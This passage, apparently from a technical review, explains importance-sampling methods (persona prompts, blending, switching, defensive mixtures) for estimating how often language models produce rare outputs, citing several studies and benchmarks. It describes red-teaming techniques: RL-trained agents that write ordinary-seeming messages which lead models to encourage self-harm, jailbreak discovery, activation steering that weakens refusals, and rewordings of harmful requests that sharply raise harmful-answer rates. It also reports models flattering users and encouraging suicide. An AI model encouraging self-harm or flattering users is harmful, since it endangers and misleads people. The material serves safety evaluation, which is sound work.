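ln p(S) = ln q(S) + ln E_{q_S}[w(y)] ≥ ln q(S) + E_{q_S}[ln w(y)].

The right-hand side is the bound. By the identity for JC, it equals ln p(S) − KL(q_S‖p_S), so it falls short by exactly the reverse KL. The same step works for a judge that gives each response a positive score s(y) instead of a yes or no:

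ln E_p[s(y)] ≥ E_q[ln s(y) + ln p(y) − ln q(y)].

In the example above, the bartender gives a lower bound of 1 in 925,000 and the music site gives 1 in 105,000. Both are correct, since the default rate is 1 in 100,000. Either bound would show that a developer had broken a promise to keep the rate below 1 in a million. A low bound can't show that such a promise was kept, because the behaviour may be rare or the persona may just write unnatural hits. The bound also holds only for exact averages, which the tester has to estimate from a sample. However, averages of logs settle much faster than averages of weights, because a single huge weight barely affects an average of logs.

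#### Training agents to write prompts

Transluce used the bound to search for user messages, without changing the system prompt. It trained language-model agents to write realistic messages that bring out a given behaviour. The training used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. If the reward is whether the target model's reply shows the behaviour, nearly every message gets no reward and the agent has nothing to learn from. Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's work, that sampling from a separate proposal model gives a smoother reward. A message that raises the default rate from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million can then get a higher reward than one that doesn't, although ordinary sampling would show no hits for either.

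A lower bound suits this purpose because the agent can't push the true bound above the true rate. It can raise its reward by making the behaviour more likely or by making the proposal's examples of the behaviour more natural. Transluce applied the method to Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, and the agents found ordinary-seeming messages that led models to encourage self-harm.

Later evidence is mixed. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) used the bound to train agents against models that refuse harmful requests. Agents trained on eight behaviours at once succeeded in 60% of attempts on 39 other behaviours against a Gemma model, compared with 7% for agents trained without the bound. But agents trained on a single behaviour made no progress in 11 of 12 tests, often because they kept refusing to write the prompts.

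The default rate for a message found this way applies only to that message. Schwettmann adds that such searches don't show how likely the situations are in the real world.

*WeirdChat*, which Transluce released in July 2026, collects the results of searches like these. It contains over 175,000 annotated transcripts from six open-weight models, grouped into more than 1,300 patterns. In one pattern, DeepSeek-V4-Flash responds in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Chowdhury and colleagues estimated how often each pattern occurs by sampling many new responses, and the rates range from about 1% to nearly 100%. Rates this high can be estimated well by counting, without a persona prompt.

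Automated search has been found to tend to exploit any gap in the definition of a behaviour. An early judge for self-harm, for example, counted advice to put ice on the skin. A search through a thousand persona prompts can likewise select the one whose outputs the judge most often miscounts as the behaviour.

### Pooling several personas

The tester doesn't have to settle on one persona. In a mixture, the software picks a persona at random for each response, with probability a₁ for persona 1, a₂ for persona 2 and so on. The proposal is then

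q_mix(y) = a₁q₁(y) + a₂q₂(y) + …,

and the weight of a hit is p(y)/q_mix(y), whichever persona wrote it.

The software already stores the probability under the persona that wrote the response, so a tester may divide by that instead. The earlier example shows what goes wrong. The default model swears by route A (an insult) with probability 0.000001 and by route B (a quoted lyric) with probability 0.000009. The bartender persona takes route A half the time, the music site persona takes route B half the time, and each takes the other's route once in a billion draws. The tester draws 500 responses from each persona.

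| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the mixture | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected hits in 1,000 draws | 250 | 250 |
| Correct weight | 0.000004 | 0.000036 |
| Weight using only the persona that wrote the hit | 0.000002 | 0.000018 |

The correct weights give (250 × 0.000004 + 250 × 0.000036)/1,000 = 0.00001, the default rate. The other weights give 0.000005, half the default rate. The second estimator is also unbiased, but only because of rare hits with enormous weights that the tester will never see. With ten personas that each covered a different route equally often, nearly every estimate would be a tenth of the default rate.

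The correct denominator, q_mix(y), also limits how much a bad persona can distort the estimate. Since q_mix(y) is at least a₁q₁(y), adding other personas can multiply the weight of a hit by at most 1/a₁ compared with using persona 1 alone. If the default model gets 10% of the draws, no weight can exceed 10. This prevents the estimates above 1, but it doesn't make it easier to find routes to the behavior that the personas miss.

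Using several personas requires more scoring, because the tester needs each hit's probability under every persona. With 16 personas, 1,000 draws and 200 hits, the total is 4,200 inferences instead of 1,200.

Xun and colleagues mixed up to 16 of their top prompts and gave each a share of the draws proportional to e raised to its average log-weight, after the empirical Bayes correction. These shares would minimise the mixture's reverse KL if no two prompts could produce the same hit. The mixture had about the same reverse KL as the single best prompt but a lower forward KL, so it covered more of the behaviour. With equal shares, the reverse KL got worse once the mixture had more than four prompts.

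### Choosing and estimating from different samples

If a tester picks the best of a thousand prompts based on 16 responses from each, reusing that prompt's 16 responses in the estimate biases the result, because the prompt was picked partly through luck in those responses.

Suppose all 1,024 candidate prompts have a true hit rate of 20% and every hit has the same weight. The average prompt gets about three hits in 16 responses, but the luckiest will probably get nine or more. An estimate from those same 16 responses would be almost three times too high. Uneven weights make this worse. Among 100 batches of 16 responses sampled under the nasty bartender prompt, at least one is practically certain to contain a quoted lyric, and the estimate of the default rate from the batch with the highest IWAE score would be at least six times the true value. Picking the prompt with the most even weights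 can instead make the estimate too low.

Statisticians call this circular analysis, and Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues list explicit measures against it among their method's improvements. The remedy is to choose the prompt, the judge and the number of draws in advance, then estimate the default rate from new responses only. Xun and colleagues drew new samples for the hit-rate test and again for the final evaluation.

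The tester can reuse the selection samples by treating the whole pool of prompts as one mixture. Suppose there are 1,024 prompts, all written in advance, with 16 draws from each. An estimate that uses every draw and puts the full mixture in the denominator involves no selection and stays unbiased. But it requires scoring every hit under all 1,024 prompts. At an average hit rate of 20%, that is over 3 million inferences, so drawing a fresh thousand samples from the chosen prompt takes far less compute.

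## Keeping the persona close to the default model

Even a well-chosen persona writes things the default model almost never would. To narrow the gap, the tester can let the default model choose some tokens or write some responses, then compute the weights from the combined distribution. The estimate stays unbiased because the proof holds for any sampling distribution that can produce every hit.

### Blending token by token

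To blend the persona with the default model, the software runs the model twice for every token, once with the persona prompt and once in the default context, each followed by the same partial reply. It averages the two sets of probabilities, draws one token from the result and adds it to both copies. If α is the default model's share,

q_α(yₜ | earlier tokens) = (1 − α) × q(yₜ | earlier tokens) + α × p(yₜ | earlier tokens).

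The weight is the default probability of the response divided by the product of these blended probabilities. Since the blended probability of a token is at least α times its default probability, no single token can multiply the weight by more than 1/α. The following example uses an even blend, α = 0.5:

| Opening word | Default probability | Persona probability | Ratio, persona alone | Ratio, even blend |
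|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The", which the bartender avoids | 0.3 | 0.001 | 300 | 2.0 |
| "Listen", which the bartender likes | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.0033 | 0.0066 |

Blending the persona with the default model greatly reduces the large weights on replies that the persona suppresses, such as the quoted lyric. Blending helps most with these replies, which cause the worst underestimates. Theatrical replies keep their tiny weights but are sampled less often.

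Blending limits the weight for each token separately, so the limit is weak for a long response. With an even blend over 200 tokens, the weight could still reach 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Blending also lowers the hit rate. If a hit needs the persona's choice at five separate tokens, an even blend makes it about 32 times rarer. Every draw also takes two inferences, but these provide both probabilities, so the hits need no further scoring.

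### Switching to the default context

The tester can also remove the persona partway through. The software samples the first k tokens with the persona prompt, places them at the start of a reply in the default context, and lets the model finish from there. After token k, the proposal and the default model are the same, so every later ratio equals 1 and

w(y) = Π p(yₜ | earlier tokens)/q(yₜ | earlier tokens), for t from 1 to k.

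Take two profane replies of 200 tokens that open with the same 20 tokens. One then calms down, and the other becomes a rant. Suppose the log-ratios add up as follows:

| | First 20 tokens | Last 180 tokens | Weight, persona throughout | Weight, switch after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm ending | −9 | −2 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 8,100 |
| Rant | −9 | −12 | 1 in 1.3 billion | 1 in 8,100 |

The weights differ by a factor of 22,000 when the persona stays in place throughout, but they are equal when sampling switches to the default model after the opening, because the default model then determines how often each ending follows that opening.

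After the switch, the default model may steer the reply back to normal, for example by following an insult with an apology. The average weight of the hits is always p(S)/q(S), so if switching brings that average closer to 1, it must also bring the hit rate q(S) closer to the default rate p(S).

To see how large a drop in the hit rate the tester can accept, suppose again that each token written under the persona adds 0.05 to the variance of the log-weight. The default model's hit rate is 1 in 100,000 replies, and the full persona's is 1 in 2.

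| Proposal | Hit rate | 1 + χ² | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona for all 200 tokens | 50% | 22,000 | 4.4 million |
| Switch after 20 tokens | 50% | 2.7 | 440 |
| Switch after 20 tokens | 1% | 2.7 | 27,000 |
| Switch after 20 tokens | 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 | 2.7 million |
| No persona | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10 million |

Switching does better than the full persona here even if it produces far fewer hits. It does worse only if the hit rate drops below about 1 in 16,000.

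After the switch, the tester samples the rest of the reply naively, so switching after any given opening reduces the variance only if naive sampling would have lower variance than sampling under the persona from that point on. Switching after zero tokens, or blending with α = 1, is just naive sampling, so Angell and colleagues' claim that both methods reduce the variance can't hold for every setting.

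The best switch point depends on where in the reply the behaviour is decided. For refusals, this may be very early. In one pair of replies that Angell and colleagues print, the refusal begins "I can't provide" and the harmful answer begins "I can provide", so a few tokens under a persona could be enough to produce the harmful opening. Profanity that first appears in a lyric at token 120 is harder to elicit this way, because the opening has to lead the default model towards quoting the song.

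Switching also reduces the work of scoring. For a commercial model that needs one short request per token, scoring 200 hits takes 4,000 requests, however long the replies are. For models that reason at length, switching removes thousands of factors from the weight. But the opening must be one that the default model might write. EleutherAI's inserted reasoning was a form of switching, and its early estimates failed because the default model was unlikely to write that reasoning.

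#### Composition

Blending and switching work well together. When they are combined, the software blends the two sets of probabilities for the first L tokens, then lets the default model finish. The weight can't exceed (1/α)^L. For an even blend, this limit is only 16 when L = 4 but 65,536 when L = 16.

Xun and colleagues tried default shares of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, each over the first 4, 16 or 32 tokens or the whole reply. They drew 16 responses for each of the 16 combinations and picked one combination by its EB-JC score and a hit-rate test. For every method they composed, composition brought the hits closer to the default model's on average, though one composed run fell just short of the required hit rate.

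### Drawing some responses without the persona

A third repair leaves each response whole. The tester draws a share λ of the responses in the default context and the rest under the persona, then treats the batch as one mixture:

q_λ(y) = λ × p(y) + (1 − λ) × q(y), and w(y) = p(y)/q_λ(y) ≤ 1/λ.

As when pooling several personas, the denominator of a response's weight is the same whichever context produced the response. The limit on the weights holds for responses of any length. Angell and colleagues also describe their token blend as a mixture, but it does not guarantee a limit that is independent of length.

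Statisticians call this a defensive mixture. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommended it as protection against a badly chosen proposal. For the plain estimator of a rare event, the limit on the weights gives

relative variance per draw ≤ 1/(λ × p(S)) − 1.

With λ = 0.1, even a useless persona therefore needs at most about ten times as many draws as naive sampling. When the persona is good, the mixture usually needs about 11% more draws than the persona alone, because it can multiply a weight by at most 1/(1 − λ).

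Hesterberg measured this increase in error in simulations that estimated a probability of 1% from 40 draws, using a proposal well suited to the event. Adding a 10% share of the original distribution raised the plain estimator's mean squared error from 0.068 to 0.075 (in squared percentage points), and a 50% share raised it to 0.13. Naive sampling had an error of about 2.5. But the 10% share reduced the self-normalised estimator's error from 4.14 to 0.24, because ordinary outcomes now appeared in the sample.

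He generally used shares between 0.1 and 0.5, with lower shares for smaller probabilities. He also advised drawing a fixed number from each part, such as exactly 100 default responses in every 1,000, because this is more accurate than choosing a part at random each time.

Taking a share of the draws from the default model still hardly helps to find hits that the persona misses. In the earlier two-route example, the persona almost never quotes a lyric, and quotations make up 90% of the default rate. If 100 of the 1,000 draws come from the default model, the chance of seeing a quotation rises from one in a million to about one in 1,100. When a quotation appears, it adds 0.01 to the estimate instead of 9. In the 99.9% of experiments without one, the estimate is still ten times too low.

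A tester who already has default responses from an ordinary evaluation should add them to the mixture. With 10,000 default responses and 1,000 new persona responses, λ is 10/11 and no weight can exceed 1.1. Each hit adds p(y)/(10,000 × p(y) + 1,000 × q(y)) to the estimate. When the persona makes that response much more likely, this is still close to what the hit would add in a sample of only the 1,000 persona responses. The chance that the sample includes a quotation is now about 9%.

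The mixture also allows a check on the software. Hesterberg points out that the average weight over all draws, including misses, should be close to 1. A persona sample alone rarely gives an average near 1 because it lacks ordinary replies. With a default share of 10%, an average far from 1 suggests a scoring error, such as a missing end token. The check requires scoring the misses, and it can't show whether the persona covers the behaviour, because the hits together contribute only one hundred-thousandth of the expected average.

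Choosing the persona by an automated search doesn't undermine any of this, as long as the final estimate uses new samples. For continuous variables, *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) proves that estimates from a defensive mixture stay unbiased when the proposal is random, and bounds their variance under certain conditions.

### Truncating and smoothing the weights

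The tester can also leave the sampling alone and change the weights afterwards. Truncation replaces every weight above a chosen limit c with c:

p̂_c(S) = (1/n) × Σᵢ min(w(yᵢ), c) · 1[yᵢ ∈ S].

*Pathfinder* (2021) credits Ionides with showing, in 2008, that truncating the importance weights makes importance sampling more efficient by reducing its variance. Truncation also biases the estimate downward, because it never raises a weight.

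In the earlier sample of 50 draws, the five hits have weights of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 14 millionths. Truncating the weights at 5 millionths lowers the estimate from 4 in 10 million to 2.2 in 10 million. It also raises the effective sample size from 1.9 to 3.5, which makes the result look more reliable even though the tester has learned nothing new about the model.

Pareto smoothing, which is gentler than truncation, fits a curve to the largest weights and replaces each with the value the curve predicts for its rank. This makes the largest weights depend less on chance. With 200 hits, it changes the top 40 weights. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* reports a lower mean squared error with smoothed weights than with plain or truncated ones.

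That recommendation is doubtful for rare behaviours, because mean squared error penalises underestimates only lightly, and a tester checking for danger should usually worry more about underestimates than overestimates. In the two-route example, truncation at 0.01 would change almost no experiment, because almost none contains a large weight. But it would remove nearly all of the one-in-a-million overestimate that keeps the estimator unbiased, leaving an expected value ten times too low. Truncation and smoothing may be useful as a second calculation, to see how much the estimate depends on a few responses, but the unmodified estimate should be reported too.

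### How the repairs worked on steered models

The main test of blending and switching on harmful answers comes from Angell and colleagues (ICML 2026). Their proposals came from activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. For harmful requests, they found a direction in those numbers associated with refusing and partly removed it. They name prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives to steering. Because they didn't use personas, their results are good evidence about the estimator but only indirect evidence about persona prompts.

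They began by sending the 313 StrongREJECT requests, without any tricks to get past the models' safeguards, to five models trained to refuse such requests. The table gives the share of requests for which the judge found a harmful answer:

| Model | One greedy answer | At least one of 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
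| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but to more requests with over 1,000 samples each.

Judge errors could inflate the right-hand column, since a single false alarm among a request's 10,000 answers is enough to count that request. A false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would by itself flag 63% of requests. The judge's rate appears to be lower, at least on Olmo's answers, because a uniform rate above about 2 in 100,000 would have flagged more requests than were flagged.

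#### Searching for the proposal

Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but moves them further from the default model's. Angell and colleagues therefore searched jointly over the steering strength, the default model's share in the blend, and the switch point. They first collected answers using randomly chosen settings, then scored each candidate combination on those answers with the cross-entropy criterion from the last section. Scoring a candidate requires only one pass over the stored answers and no new sampling.

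The search used 10% of the requests, and the combination it selected was then applied to all of them. On each of the five models, this combination gave a lower mean squared error than the other steering strengths tested. The same search would work for a persona prompt, choosing among prompts instead of steering strengths. Using a single setting for every request is convenient, but it may cover some requests poorly.

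#### Agreement with counting

With 1,000 steered answers per request, the estimates mostly agreed with counts from 10,000 default answers. They approached those counts faster than naive sampling did as the number of answers grew. Sampling 500 steered answers gave a nonzero rate for more requests than sampling 1,000 default answers did.

Angell and colleagues say the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates around 1 in 10,000. Those factors match the ratios of the sample sizes they compared, so they don't show how large the reduction would be for rarer behaviours. The factors also leave out the sampling needed to set up the proposal.

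The reference counts are unreliable when the rate is low. In 10,000 samples, a behavior with a rate of 1 in 10,000 produces about one hit. Even with ten hits, the estimate is 1 in 1,000 with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

Excluding requests with no hits in the reference biases the comparison. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of being kept, and if it is kept, its reference rate is at least 1 in 10,000. A perfectly accurate estimate for that request would then look at least ten times too low. Some of the disagreement for the rarest cases may therefore come from the reference rather than the method.

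#### Sycophancy and hallucination

They also estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flatter the user or invent facts. Each trait had 20 harmless but leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of an octopus that lives in trees. The researchers used persona prompts only to build the steering. The model answered questions under system prompts that encouraged the trait and under ordinary ones, and they used the average difference in its internal activity between the two to steer it.

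At every sample size, the weighted estimates came at least as close as naive sampling did to the rate counted in 10,000 default answers. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait. This is encouraging, because these traits don't depend on getting past a refusal. But Angell and colleagues chose questions because their rates were measurable, and they say that a typical safe question has a negligible chance of producing either trait. All their tests used single questions and models that don't reason before answering, and steering required access to the models' weights.

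### One request in 25 wordings

Angell and colleagues then asked xAI's Grok-3 to reword each StrongREJECT request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests, which left 309. The middle columns below show the estimated rates for one request about spreading hostility towards foreigners. The last two columns show the share of 100 requests that got at least one harmful answer in 100 draws from the default model.

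| Model | One request, original | Its worst rewording | 100 requests, original | Their worst rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9 in 10 million | 19% | 5% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% | 17% | 64% |

For Llama, the wording of the request changed the estimated rate by a factor of about two million. Some of the low estimates may be low because sampling missed a route to the behaviour, and picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to select an overestimate. But the last two columns are direct counts, which don't depend on the importance weights, and they also show a large effect of wording. Some of this effect may come from changes in meaning, since in one printed example the rewording drops the second half of the request.

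A recovered rate applies only to the exact prompt it was estimated for. An estimate for a single wording, however small its error bar, doesn't justify a statement such as "the model gives harmful answers to this kind of request one time in a million." A tester who can take 10,000 draws will probably learn more from 400 draws on each of 25 wordings than from all 10,000 on one.

Angell and colleagues used the spread across requests to predict the worst case. If F(τ) is the fraction of requests with a rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

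1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 1% of requests have a rate above 10%, for example, a batch of 100 has a 63% chance of containing one. An estimate of F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings predicted the other 70% well. That test was fairly easy, because a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both groups. Real users may send requests unlike any of those in the test.

Rewordings could also improve the estimate for the original prompt. If a reworded prompt produces harmful answers 28% of the time, a hundred samples from the default model will include about 28, with no persona or steering. The tester can compute how probable these answers are under the persona prompt to look for kinds of harmful answer that the persona rarely produces. The tester could also use the reworded prompt as the proposal, weighting each answer by its probability under the original prompt divided by its probability under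 the reworded one.

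## How closely prompted samples match the real rare outputs

PosteriorBench, which Xun and colleagues released in November 2026, is the most direct test of system prompts as proposals. They collected hundreds of real hits for each behaviour, which normally takes more sampling than a tester can do, and used them to measure how far a prompted model's hits are from the default model's.

### Twenty-one tasks with known rates

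Xun and colleagues picked 20 short English opening user messages at random from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Of the 140 pairs of message and behaviour, 108 produced at least 500 default hits, enough to estimate the rate accurately. For each behaviour, the benchmark uses the messages with the lowest, median and highest rates among those pairs, which makes 21 tasks.

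| Behaviour | Lowest rate | Median rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An em dash | 1 in 280 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 13 |
| A Chinese character | 1 in 290 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 10 |
| The word "ChatGPT" | 1 in 98,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 270 |
| A profane word | 1 in 56,000 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 4,200 |
| The word "goblin" | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
| "It's not X, it's Y" | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 160 |
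| A word three times in a row | 1 in 56,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 1,300 |

Each method is given the model and the text rule and must produce a proposal. Xun and colleagues then draw 1,024 new responses from the proposal. If at least 10% are hits, they compute the forward KL from 250 real hits withheld from all methods, and the reverse KL from up to 128 of the proposal's own hits. They cap any one hit's contribution at 50 nats, because a single real hit with zero probability under the proposal would otherwise make the forward KL infinite. If fewer than 10% are hits, the proposal gets the scores of a dummy that always returns the same hit, including a forward KL of 50. Caps between 10 and 200 nats gave the same comparisons between methods.

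A method's compute is measured by the number of inferences it takes to build the proposal. This count is within a factor of two of the real compute, but it leaves out the larger model that writes the candidate prompts, so it slightly understates how much compute prompting uses.

### Prompting levels off early

Xun and colleagues compared prompting and steering with several kinds of training. In the simplest, supervised fine-tuning, they sample the default model until they have a set of real hits, then train a copy of the model on them.

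Prompting took little compute, but it improved little beyond about 100,000 inferences. Even when EB-JC could choose from as many as 131,072 candidate prompts, which takes over 2 million sampled responses, the extra candidates hardly helped. Fine-tuning kept improving and caught up with prompting after about a million inferences.

The other five training methods came from earlier research on steering a model's output towards a target distribution. They sample from the model during training, in the hope that hits become more common as it learns. None was clearly better than plain fine-tuning. At about 500,000 inferences, fine-tuning averaged a forward KL of 10.0 and a reverse KL of 17.2, while GFlowNet, the closest of the five on forward KL, averaged 13.5 and 20.5. The five methods failed mostly on tasks with rates below 1 in 10,000, where they find few hits to learn from.

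Fine-tuning has the same problem, since it also needs real hits. A million inferences supplied 304 training hits for the median task, but would supply only about eight for the rarest. The fine-tuned model did learn something general from its training hits, since a sampler that repeated them at random had a higher KL divergence than the model in both directions on every task.

The match depended heavily on how prompts were chosen and used. Prompts chosen by hit rate from a pool of 1,024 had forward and reverse KLs of about 33 and 36 nats. On the full set of 108 pairs, EB-JC had the lowest KL in both directions at every pool size above one, followed by IWAE and then hit rate. Mixing prompts lowered the forward KL, and composition lowered both KLs. Composition generally helped most where the KL was highest, which suggests that these proposals were changing the model's behavior too much.

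### One prompt in detail

In one task, the small Qwen model is asked to explain what "get sandbagged" means, and a reply counts as a hit if it contains a certain swear word. The default rate is 0.0000562, so naive sampling takes about 18,000 draws per hit. EB-JC picked the persona prompt for this task in the search of about 19,000 samples mentioned earlier.

The chosen prompt has a hit rate of 28%, about 5,000 times the default rate, but its forward KL is 25.1 nats and its reverse KL is 25.2 nats. In the printed examples, the default model gives a dictionary-style definition of the phrase that happens to include swearing, while the prompted model writes in capitals that the reader has fallen for a scam.

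The exponential of 25.1 is about 80 billion. Dividing by the hit rate of 28%, as the sample-size theorem requires, gives about 280 billion draws, or 16 million times as many as naive sampling needs. At that hit rate, the prompt would do better than naive sampling by this standard only if its forward KL were below ln(0.28/0.0000562), or 8.5 nats.

Those figures are for the prompt on its own, without composition. Xun and colleagues give composed results as averages over tasks, with no composed score for this one, but the limit on composed weights gives a rough idea of what to expect. The forward KL equals the average of ln w(y) over the default model's hits, plus ln(q(S)/p(S)). With an even blend over the first four tokens, no weight can exceed 16, so if the hit rate stayed at 28%, the forward KL could be at most

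ln 16 + 8.5 = 11.3 nats.

That would be much better than 25.1, but at this upper limit the composed prompt would still need 16 times as many draws as naive sampling. The true value could be well below the limit. The hit rate would probably fall too, because the default model would write everything after the fourth token.

The same calculation works for the other four tasks with reported scores. Each entry below is e^KL divided by the hit rate, based on a single run. The entries don't include the work of building the proposal.

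| Task | Naive sampling | Prompt chosen by EB-JC | Mixture of up to 16 prompts | Fine-tuned on real hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book review, em dash | 40 | 430,000 | 92,000 | 8 |
| Book review, "goblin" | 9,000 | 19,000 | 6,400 | 50 |
| Networking tools, "ChatGPT" | 20,000 | 97 million | 730,000 | 34 |
| "Get sandbagged", profanity | 18,000 | 280 billion | 5.6 million | 120 |
| Video game empathy, profanity | 56,000 | 4.9 billion | 960 million | 5,100 |

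The prompted entries are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The theorem assumes that the log-ratio is similar for nearly all of the default model's hits, which is probably false when the average is 20 nats or more. A prompt may produce some real hits easily and almost never produce others. Even with this imprecision, prompting compares poorly with naive sampling. Only the goblin mixture needs fewer draws, and only slightly fewer.

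The goblin task may be easier because a reply can mention goblins without changing tone. The default model's example is a pompous book review that mentions sea goblins, and the prompted replies are also pompous book reviews that mention goblins. The profanity prompts, however, changed the whole style of the reply.

### How accurate the estimated rates were

Xun and colleagues also compared estimates of p(S) from 960 draws per proposal with the counted rates. They measured the error as |ln(p̂(S)/p(S))|, which is 2.3 when an estimate is ten times too high or too low. The counts are accurate enough that nearly all of this error comes from the proposals.

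| Proposal | Average error, in nats | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts chosen by EB-JC, and mixtures | about 3 to 4.5 | 20 to 90 |
| Fine-tuned on real hits, largest budget | 1.4 | 4 |
| The same, with composition | 1.2 | 3.3 |

Prompting levelled off at the error in the first row. The errors were mostly underestimates, so a tester who used a selected prompt on these tasks would typically have reported a rate dozens of times too low. This is an average over 21 tasks, and some prompted estimates were presumably close while others were off by far more. If none of the 960 draws was a hit, the researchers substituted the default probability of one hit written by another model, which counts the run as a very large error without making the average infinite.

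Both KLs were good guides to accuracy. Across 4,968 proposals that reached the required hit rate, the Spearman correlation (which compares two rankings) with the size of the error was 0.90 for the forward KL and 0.85 for the reverse KL. That is reassuring for EB-JC, which ranks prompts by reverse KL and doesn't need any real hits. But these correlations pool very good and very bad proposals from every method and task. They may well be weaker among the ten best prompts for a single behaviour, which are the ones a tester has to choose between.

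#### What counting would have given

The benchmark's rates are high enough that counting hits in default responses would have been more accurate than prompting with the same number of inferences. If a tester used 100,000 inferences, the point at which prompting stops improving much, on default responses, the expected number of hits would be at least 11 on 13 of the 21 tasks, giving a relative error of 30% or less. On the other eight, it would be between one and six. The rarest task has a 36% chance of producing no hits, but apart from such cases, even these small counts would usually give estimates within a factor of a few of the true rate.

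Counting hits also gives a more accurate estimate than fine-tuning here. At the largest budget, fine-tuning uses about 3 million default draws, which would yield around 30 hits even for the rarest task. Dividing hits by draws estimates the default rate with a relative error of just under 20%. Training a model on the same hits and drawing 960 responses from it gave estimates that were typically off by a factor of four. More draws from the fine-tuned model would reduce that error, but the tester can get the better estimate by counting before training starts.

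If a behaviour occurs once in a billion responses, counting occurrences in ordinary samples is impractical, but writing and testing prompts takes about as much work as it does for more common behaviours. Even an estimate 50 times too low would be informative. We don't know whether prompted estimates stay that close at such low rates, because the benchmark stops at about 1 in 100,000. Yang and colleagues tested rates down to 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in GPT-2, their estimates from 128 draws were typically within a factor of 16 in 95% of runs, but they trained the proposal model's weights instead of using persona prompts.

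#### The 10% rule

The required hit rate may also make proposals look worse as estimators than they need to be. The number of draws needed grows exponentially with KL, but only in inverse proportion to the hit rate. When Xun and colleagues lowered the requirement to 1% for the training methods, the versions submitted for fine-tuning came mostly from earlier in training. Their median hit rate fell from 24% to 7.9%, but their average forward KL fell from 10.0 to 4.6 and their average reverse KL from 17.2 to 7.4. With these typical values, the sample-size formula gives about 92,000 draws before the change and 1,300 after.

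Prompts might benefit in the same way. In the earlier em dash task, the bare instruction had the lowest hit rate and the lowest KLs of the four prompts. A tester who only wants to estimate the rate should probably still consider gentle prompts, even if they produce hits only 1% or 2% of the time.

### Steering worked for some behaviours only

For each task, Xun and colleagues tried 97 steering settings, which varied the vector, the layer and the strength. Steering reached the required hit rate in every run on 12 of the 21 tasks and never reached it on the other nine. Whether steering worked depended much more on the behaviour than on its rarity. Across the 108 pairs, it always worked for em dashes, profanity, repeated words and Chinese characters, and always failed for "ChatGPT", "goblin" and the "it's not X, it's Y" phrasing.

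Reaching the hit rate didn't make the hits realistic either. On the "get sandbagged" task, steering produced the swear word in 20% of replies, but the forward KL was at its 50-nat cap. The printed replies are strings of broken words and obscenities.

This seems to conflict with the results of Angell and colleagues, who used steering to match counted rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The difference may be partly because they chose the steering strength and the composition setting together, whereas Xun and colleagues added composition afterwards and skipped it where steering had failed. The behaviour being measured probably matters more. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests can often still answer them, so weakening the refusal may produce answers much like those it gives on the rare occasions when it complies. A model that rarely mentions goblins has no comparable refusal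 to weaken. If this is right, prompts that weaken a refusal could also work better than the benchmark's averages suggest, as long as they don't change the style of the answer.

### Larger models

Xun and colleagues repeated the training-free tests on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, which have over 30 times as many parameters as the small Qwen model. They tested each model on two tasks, all with the message "How to excel in life without being genetically gifted?" The reference rates came from about a million default responses for Qwen and 10 million for Gemma.

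Every method still had a high KL. EB-JC was again the best way to choose a prompt, and composition again lowered both KLs of the bare instruction, of steering and, with one exception, of the selected prompts. Chinese characters are the one behaviour that they tested on all three models with the same message:

| Model | Default rate | Reverse KL, bare instruction | Reverse KL, steering |
|---|---|---|---|
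| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 in 110 | 23.9 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1 in 390 | 28.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 1 in 10,700 | 88.2 | 37.5 |

When instructed to include at least one Chinese character in the first sentence, Gemma produces hits that are extremely unlike its default ones, with a reverse KL more than three times that of either Qwen model. This may be because a larger or more heavily trained model puts most of its probability on fewer continuations, which makes any change of style very improbable by default. But the comparison covers only one message and one behaviour, and the models come from different developers. For the "it's not X, it's Y" phrasing, steering had a higher reverse KL than the instruction on both Qwen models, so the table doesn't show that steering is generally better.

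At any rate, nothing in these tests suggests that the poor results come from using a tiny model.

### Two behaviours that need a judge

In the other extension, Xun and colleagues kept the small model but dropped the text rules and the 50-token limit. They tested two behaviours from the WeirdChat catalogue: encouraging the user to commit suicide and claiming to have a physical body. The model answered the same question about excelling in life, in up to 2,048 tokens. Gemma-4-31B-it judged each reply without seeing the system prompt. GPT-6 Sol then checked the replies that Gemma had flagged, and a reply counted as a hit only if both judges flagged it.

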